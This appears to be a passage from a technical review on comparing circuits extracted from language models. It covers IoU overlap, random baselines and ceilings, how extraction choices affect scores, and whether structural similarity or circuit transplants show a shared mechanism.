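The head overlap of 0.666 is mostly an artefact of how ties were broken, rather than evidence of a shared circuit. Sheng and Fu ranked heads by how many of the circuit's edges pass through them, and many heads had the same count. Their program broke ties in numerical order, which favours the same head numbers in both models. If the same 100 heads tied for all ten places in two models, a fixed order would give an IoU of 1, while random choices would give about 0.05. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, their measured overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.028, with the same circuits and edge counts.

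The score of 0.666 was above the size-matched baseline of 0.199, with a *p*-value below 0.001, but this significance test did not reveal the problem. The baseline draws only from heads that the fixed order had already put in some top-ten list, so the test shows that the lists are alike but cannot identify the cause of the similarity.

They also ranked the heads using a version of EAP-IG that scores individual weights, and this ranking had no ties at the cut-off. The average IoU was 0.00585, compared with a chance level of 0.00534. One shared head in one of the nine tasks would give that average. This analysis used models from a different training seed, so it does not directly correct the 0.666. The low overlap is unsurprising because head numbers do not correspond between separately trained models.

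Repeated extraction from the same model gave an IoU of 0.78 to 0.80 for edge groups. This is well above the size-matched baseline of about 0.60 for the dense model, but barely above the baseline of 0.75 to 0.77 for the sparse model. Baselines are this high when the selections include most of the available groups. For example, two random selections of ten groups out of 12 have an IoU of about 0.71. The order of the groups was more informative than the sets. Agreement between the rankings was 0.86 to 0.88 for the two models, compared with about 0.4 for shuffled rankings.

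The score of 0.78 for repeated extractions shows that extraction is fairly repeatable in this setting. It is not an exact upper limit for the score of 0.163 between the models, because the repeated extractions used a different training seed, a different implementation, and baselines drawn from a different pool of groups.

The last two rows of the table show why a baseline should always be reported. Before reinforcement learning, the dense and sparse models overlapped almost three times as much with four layers as with eight. But a four-layer model has fewer groups to choose from, and at both depths the score is about what random selection would give. Without a baseline, the difference in raw scores could be mistaken for evidence that shallow models are more likely to share a circuit.

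### How choices in the extraction change the score

The threshold used to set circuit size affects how much overlap to expect by chance. For one type of graph, Sheng and Fu kept the smallest circuit they tested that stayed within a chosen loss limit. When they lowered that limit from 0.20 to 0.04, the average share of components in the circuit rose from 24% to 36%. That increase alone would raise the chance IoU of two such circuits from 0.13 to 0.22. The lower limit also changed which of their three training conditions had the largest circuit.

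A threshold also causes trouble when scores near it are almost equal. Petković, Škrlj and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzzy Jaccard Index*, illustrate this with two rankings in which neighbouring items have swapped places (first with second, third with fourth and so on). The IoU is 0 for the top item, 1 for the top two, 0.5 for the top three and 1 again for the top four, even if the swapped items' scores differ by a tiny amount. Their index gives an item below the cut-off partial membership, equal to its score divided by the score at the cut-off. An item with a score of 95 counts as 0.95 if the last item above the cut-off has 100. They also plot the result for every possible cut-off to show whether the similarity depends on a particular one. Researchers could add up these partial memberships by coarse label to compare two different models.

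The choice of prompts matters about as much. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5% of edges for different versions of the same task in the same model. The average IoU for each combination of task, model and type of variation was between 0.30 and 0.66, far above the 0.026 expected by chance but far below the 1 that identical circuits would score. A comparison of two models therefore needs to use the same prompts for both, or the wording could account for much of the difference between their circuits.

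The choice of corrupted prompts can also change the measured similarity, because it determines which information the patching removes. Kong and colleagues found that using a different corruption doubled the edge IoU between two models on recipient naming. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, and in GPT-2 small the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. They conclude that a circuit depends on the size of the disturbance as well as on the task.

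Changing the settings within a single method can have an even larger effect. For the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one EAP-IG circuit had 28 edges and another had 10. They shared only three edges, for an IoU of 0.086. One run replaced activations with averages and summed the scores over prompts, while the other used activations from corrupted prompts and took the median. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so neither is preferable by this test of faithfulness. The low IoU is partly due to the difference in size, since circuits with 28 and 10 edges cannot have an IoU above 0.36.

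Chance similarity also depends on how finely the graph divides the model. Single weights, edges, heads and groups of edges all have different chance levels, and two circuits can match at one level but not at another. Some graphs also separate each head's query and key inputs. Suppose the previous-token head feeds the induction head's key in circuit A, but feeds its query in an otherwise identical circuit. With a single node for both inputs, all six edges match and the IoU is 1. With separate nodes, five of the seven distinct edges match and the IoU is 0.71. Sheng and Fu found that this choice changed the average share of nodes in a circuit by at most 0.024 at their main threshold, but they did not test its effect on overlap between models.

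### A procedure for reporting a comparison

Sheng and Fu recommend stating the type of graph, the extraction rule and threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, the treatment of queries and keys, the random baseline, and the level at which the circuits are compared. With the repeated extractions that Méloux and colleagues recommend, this suggests the following procedure for two models:

1. Fix the task, clean and corrupted prompts, performance metric, extraction method, type of node, labels and size threshold before looking at any scores, and use the same ones for both models.
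2. Extract each model's circuit many times from new samples of prompts, and break ties at random each time. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, repeated its whole comparison with five such samples.
3. Compare every circuit from one model with every circuit from the other. The mean is the score, and the spread shows how much it depends on the sample.
4. Compare the circuits from each model with one another. This gives two ceilings, one per model, and both belong in the report.
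5. Generate at least 1,000 random pairs of circuits under each null model. State the mean score, and how often a random pair scores at least as high as the real one.
6. Change the threshold, the corrupted prompts, the type of node and the treatment of queries and keys, one at a time. Recalculate the baseline and the ceilings along with the score, because all of them can move.
7. State the sizes and faithfulness of the circuits next to the scores.

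The formula (score − baseline)/(ceiling − baseline) combines the score with both reference points into a single number, which is 0 at the chance level and 1 at the ceiling. If repeated extractions of circuits A and B had an average similarity of 0.80, their node score of 0.67 and baseline of 0.31 would give 0.73. The formula is unreliable when the ceiling is close to the baseline. In Sheng and Fu's sparse model the gap was only about 0.03, so an error of 0.01 in the score would change the result by about 0.33.

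## Does structural similarity indicate a shared mechanism?

A score well above chance and close to the ceiling shows that two circuits have a similar structure. Researchers usually also want to know whether the two models solve the task in the same way. Structure is an imperfect guide to this, because circuits with the same structure can perform different computations, and a single mechanism can produce several different circuits.

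Checking whether structurally similar circuits share a mechanism requires a separate test of function. In the most common test, researchers transplant a circuit. They take the edges they found under one condition, corrupt every other edge, and measure how well the model performs under another condition. This is possible within a single model or between two models whose components have the same names.

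### One mechanism, several circuits

Suppose either of circuit B's two previous-token heads would be enough on its own. A method that deletes unnecessary edges would then drop one head, and tiny differences between prompts could determine which. One extraction might keep only the head in layer 4 and another only the head in layer 5. Each circuit would have eight edges, six shared, so their edge IoU would be 6/10 even though the model computes the answer the same way both times. With four depth bins, the IoU would be 1, since both heads have the label H1. Coarse labels hide this variation as long as the interchangeable heads fall into the same bin.

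Real models do contain such spare routes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work in which other heads compensated when researchers knocked out an important one. It also describes a study by Méloux and colleagues, separate from their work on resampled prompts, that exhaustively searched very small networks trained on Boolean functions. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms consistent with the same network. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in language models.

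*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether such differences can be mistaken for a difference in mechanism. It uses a pure copying task in which the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model should answer with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt are about equally common in the training data, and each condition uses a different frequency band. A fifth condition, the control, samples words by their natural frequency. The study ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

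Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the four models with at least 160 million parameters, the gap in edge IoU was 0.013 to 0.032, and the confidence intervals excluded zero. By other measures, the circuits looked specialized. In the largest model, only 15.4% of the edges found in at least one circuit appeared under all five conditions, compared with 65.5% in the smallest.

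The circuits nevertheless worked almost equally well on one another's inputs. In the four larger models, they averaged 0.88 to 0.96 accuracy on their own band and 0.86 to 0.95 on the others. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy by themselves. Edges unique to one condition had zero accuracy by themselves, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three extractions.

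A further test started with the core, which is the set of edges common to all conditions, and added each band's "specific" edges. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band the edges came from and by 0.733 on the other bands. The paper defines specific edges as those found in only one condition, but in all five models the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. The test therefore probably added every edge outside the core. That doesn't weaken the main conclusion, but it means this test largely repeats the transfer result.

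Previous-token heads were more common in the core than elsewhere in all five models, and induction heads were also more common there in the three largest. In the 1-billion-parameter model, every head labelled as an induction head was in the core. Heads that mainly attend to the first token were rarer there. The part of the circuit that persists when the inputs change is therefore the same pairing of previous-token and induction heads as in circuits A and B, and much of what varies is in other heads.

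Some of the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. One test copied the last token's residual stream from one prompt into another. The four larger models then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whichever bands the prompts came from. But this worked best in layers near the output, and in two models the best layer was the last. By then the stream largely encodes the answer, so the test provides little evidence of how the model arrived at it.

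The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reached 71.7% on rare words. The paper attributes this difference to size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the others' edges. Repeating the experiment with subject-verb agreement supports that explanation, because rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

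### When different circuits do mean different mechanisms

A control in the same paper shows that a low score can still be informative, even though circuits can differ this much without a difference in mechanism. The control used ten small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, trained on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to follow. Under one rule, the model had to find the earlier occurrence of a query token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorized in training.

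Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, knocking out the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorized answers, and knocking out the MLP blocks did the reverse. The two rules therefore relied on different parts of those six models, which the study established before extracting any circuits.

Repeated circuits for the same rule had an IoU of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an IoU of 0.211, and a circuit for one rule reached an accuracy of 0.577 on the other rule, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing between the two rules' answers.

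Raw IoU alone would not separate this case very clearly from the copying task, where circuits in the largest Pythia model overlapped by only 0.366 between bands. The chance level and the ceiling make the contrast much sharper. Rescaling the scores between these two reference points gives:

| Comparison | IoU | Chance level | Ceiling | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.066 | 0.589 | 0.94 |
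| Word frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.366 | 0.014 | 0.385 | 0.95 |
| Two rules, small transformers | 0.211 | 0.141 | 0.789 | 0.11 |

*Chance levels for the Pythia models follow from the average size of their circuits.*

The other three Pythia models also have rescaled scores between 0.94 and 0.97. In this case, a structural score distinguishes one mechanism from two once it has both reference points. However, circuit size explains part of the low score for the two rules. The copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges and the memorization circuits had 29 to 47, so even if every edge of the smaller circuit were also in the larger one, the IoU would be only about 0.46 for typical sizes. The two rules were also an extreme case, since one ran mainly through attention heads and the other through MLP blocks. Two mechanisms that share most of their components would be much harder to tell apart.

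### The same wiring, different computations

A high score can mislead too, because a graph records which components are connected but not what they compute. Suppose two heads feed an MLP block. One writes *x* = 1 if the subject of the sentence is plural, and the other writes *y* = 1 if the sentence is a question. Otherwise they write 0. A neuron in the block then computes max(0, *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* + *b*), and its output depends on the weights:

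| *w*₁, *w*₂, *b* | Neither | Plural only | Question only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron detects plural questions with the first set of weights, anything that is plural or a question with the second, and plural statements with the third. All three circuits have the same nodes, edges, depths and head roles, so they are identical under overlap, kernels, motif counts and role graphs. Recording whether each edge raises or lowers the neuron's output would distinguish the third circuit from the first two, but not the first two from each other, because they differ only in the constant *b*.

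Role labels can also hide internal differences in real models, as they do for the copy-suppression heads of GPT-2 small and Pythia. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study by Franco and colleagues in which the same mover head carried different internal signals when the recipient-naming task was worded differently. The head still did its usual job, so a comparison by role would have missed the change.

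### Does overlap predict transfer?

In a 2024 study of GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits' structural overlap with transfer, which is how well the circuit for one task works on another. For each of nine tasks, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on every other task. They had added three of the tasks to the original set because those tasks' circuits were likely to work on an existing task. Without such pairs, there would have been almost no successful transfer to predict from overlap.

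Faithfulness on the other task correlated with both node IoU (0.86) and edge IoU (0.83). A linear fit on node IoU explained 74% of the variance, and adding edge IoU did not improve it. These correlations are strong, but they depend heavily on task pairs at the extremes. Most pairs of unrelated tasks had low overlap and almost no transfer, while close variants of the same task had high overlap and good transfer.

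Intermediate overlap was a poor predictor of whether one task's circuit would work on another. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming the category a word belongs to (diamonds are gems) had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of the later-year task had a similar node IoU, 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues point out that the category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably helped it work on other tasks.

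A few edges can also matter far more than the rest. The edge from the embedding to the first MLP block was essential for subject-verb agreement. Plain EAP did not rank that edge highly, and its circuits were completely unfaithful until they included about 1,000 edges. IoU gives this edge the same weight as any other. The paper suggests an edit distance weighted by each edge's importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

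*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found almost no relationship between overlap and transfer within each model, in contrast to the strong correlations described above. This is probably because nearly every circuit in that study transferred well, which left little variation for overlap to predict. The study also found that pooling models can create relationships that don't exist within any of them. For 47 of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, a correlation across all five models disappeared or reversed within individual models. A structural measure that seems to predict function across many models may therefore only reflect differences in their size.

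### Transfer in one direction

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives the most detailed evidence on the middle range because it compares versions of the same task. It changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks, for example by naming three people instead of two or asking about a different item in a list. For each version, it took the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

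The study tested 136 pairs of versions. It counted a transfer as a failure if the transplanted circuit fell short of the target version's own circuit by more than the noise from sampling test prompts.

| Outcome | Pairs | Median edge IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Overlap was lower when neither circuit transferred, but it did not distinguish two-way from one-way transfer. The clearest example of one-way transfer comes from Qwen, on a task where the model reads which object is in each of eight boxes and then names the object in one of them. The circuit for questions about the first box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuit for the eighth box did transfer to questions about the first. The two circuits had an IoU of 0.41, but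 a symmetric score like IoU cannot show that transfer worked in only one direction. Recall would not show it either, because the circuits were the same size and each contained about 58% of the other.

These counts probably overstate how often mechanisms differ. The median margin for a failure was 5.6 percentage points, so a fairly small loss could count as one. The margin reflected the choice of test prompts but not the variation between repeated extractions. Also, 101 of the 136 pairs came from the box task, while all nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions.

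The study's other main result concerns a circuit that combines mechanisms, extracted in Llama from an equal mixture of addition and box questions. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit 0.12 on addition, so neither explained the other task. The mixed circuit reached 0.92 on addition, the same as the dedicated addition circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.60 for the dedicated box circuit.

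Only 43% of the mixed circuit's edges were in the addition circuit, which gives an IoU of about 0.27 for two circuits of equal size. Yet on addition prompts the two were equally faithful. (The effect is common but not universal. With plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, the circuit from this mixture reached 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes.)

This matters for comparing two models because a circuit can be faithful whether it contains one mechanism or two. If one model handles all the prompts the same way and another handles half of them differently, extracting a single circuit from each would obscure the difference. The study suggests grouping prompts by their attribution scores before extracting circuits. In the seven cases where neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the two versions. For the other pairs, it was not consistently more informative than splitting the prompts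 at random. It could still help researchers check for very different mechanisms before they compare two models.

### Transplants between a base model and its tuned version

Of these tests, only the one in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* crosses from one model to another. The paper studies how an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimate towards it. It extracted separate circuits for low and high numbers in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions.

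At 5% of the edges, the low-number and high-number circuits within one model had an IoU of 0.49 to 0.55, and the circuits of a base model and its tuned version had an IoU of 0.47 to 0.49. The two comparisons show nearly the same structural similarity, but transfer was quite different. Within a model, a circuit for one kind of number recovered almost as much of the effect for the other kind as that kind's own circuit did, averaged over circuit sizes.

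For high numbers, circuits often transferred between base and tuned models about as well as within a model. For low numbers, they transferred less well. Qwen2.5-7B's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.917, but the tuned model's edges reached only 0.291 in its place. In the tuned Llama model, using the base model's edges lowered faithfulness from 0.408 to 0.166, though this drop is harder to interpret because the model's own circuit was not very faithful to begin with. Transplanted circuits still did much better than random ones overall, so tuning evidently did not create an unrelated mechanism.

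A successful transplant between two models shows that the same connections are sufficient in both, but not that they compute the same thing, because only the list of edges moves and the receiving model runs them with its own weights. For example, if one model used the plural-question neuron described above and another used the neuron for plural statements, each model's edges would work perfectly in the other, because both neurons need the same two connections. Copying activations from one model into the other would be a stricter test, and may be feasible for a base model and its tuned version because the tuned version starts from the base model's weights.

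### Why this test fails across architectures

A circuit can be transplanted into another model only if all its edges exist there and connect corresponding components. Separately trained models rarely meet this condition, so a failed transplant between them would not show whether they share a mechanism.

Translating the edges into coarse labels does not solve the problem, because each label covers too many edges. In GPT-2 small, H2→H4 covers every connection from the 36 heads in the second quarter of the layers to the 36 in the last. With separate query, key and value inputs, that is 3,888 edges, or 12% of the graph. A circuit translated this way would keep far more of the model than the original circuit, and could work for that reason alone.

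In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping every outgoing edge of each component in the core, instead of only the edges ACDC had selected, raised the core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. Anyone who tests a translated circuit would therefore need to compare it with random sets of labels that cover equally many edges.

Copying activations between Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B would require researchers to train a map, because the residual stream has 768 dimensions in the first model and 2,048 in the second. If the patched model then gave the right answer, the map might have computed part of it.

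Researchers can still test the same causal prediction separately in each model. For circuits A and B, they might predict that knocking out all the previous-token heads together stops the induction heads from finding the right token, which in turn weakens the mover heads. Saanum and colleagues tested one such link between roles in several model families. This approach doesn't require shared edge names, but it only tests connections that researchers already expect to find.

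### Testing the measures on known algorithms

The best way to validate a structural measure would be to apply it to models whose algorithms researchers already know. The two-rule transformers come close, but they learned their own ways of carrying out each rule, so researchers don't know exactly which edges belong in the correct circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges that the control does not test whether extraction recovers edges planted in advance. It also compares the two rules' circuits only within each model.

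Those six models could be used for a first test across models, since their heads have no common numbering. A useful measure should score two models' copying circuits as more similar than one model's copying circuit and the other's memorization circuit. Binned overlap could use only four layers, and the contrast between attention heads and MLP blocks might make the test too easy for measures that summarize circuits by component type.

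A harder version would use two algorithms that both depend on attention, each built by hand into models with different numbers of layers and heads. Researchers would then know which pairs of models share an algorithm and could check how often each measure ranks those pairs above the others. They could also duplicate some heads or add spare routes to see whether a measure penalizes harmless duplication, and change the weights while keeping the graph fixed to see which differences it cannot detect.
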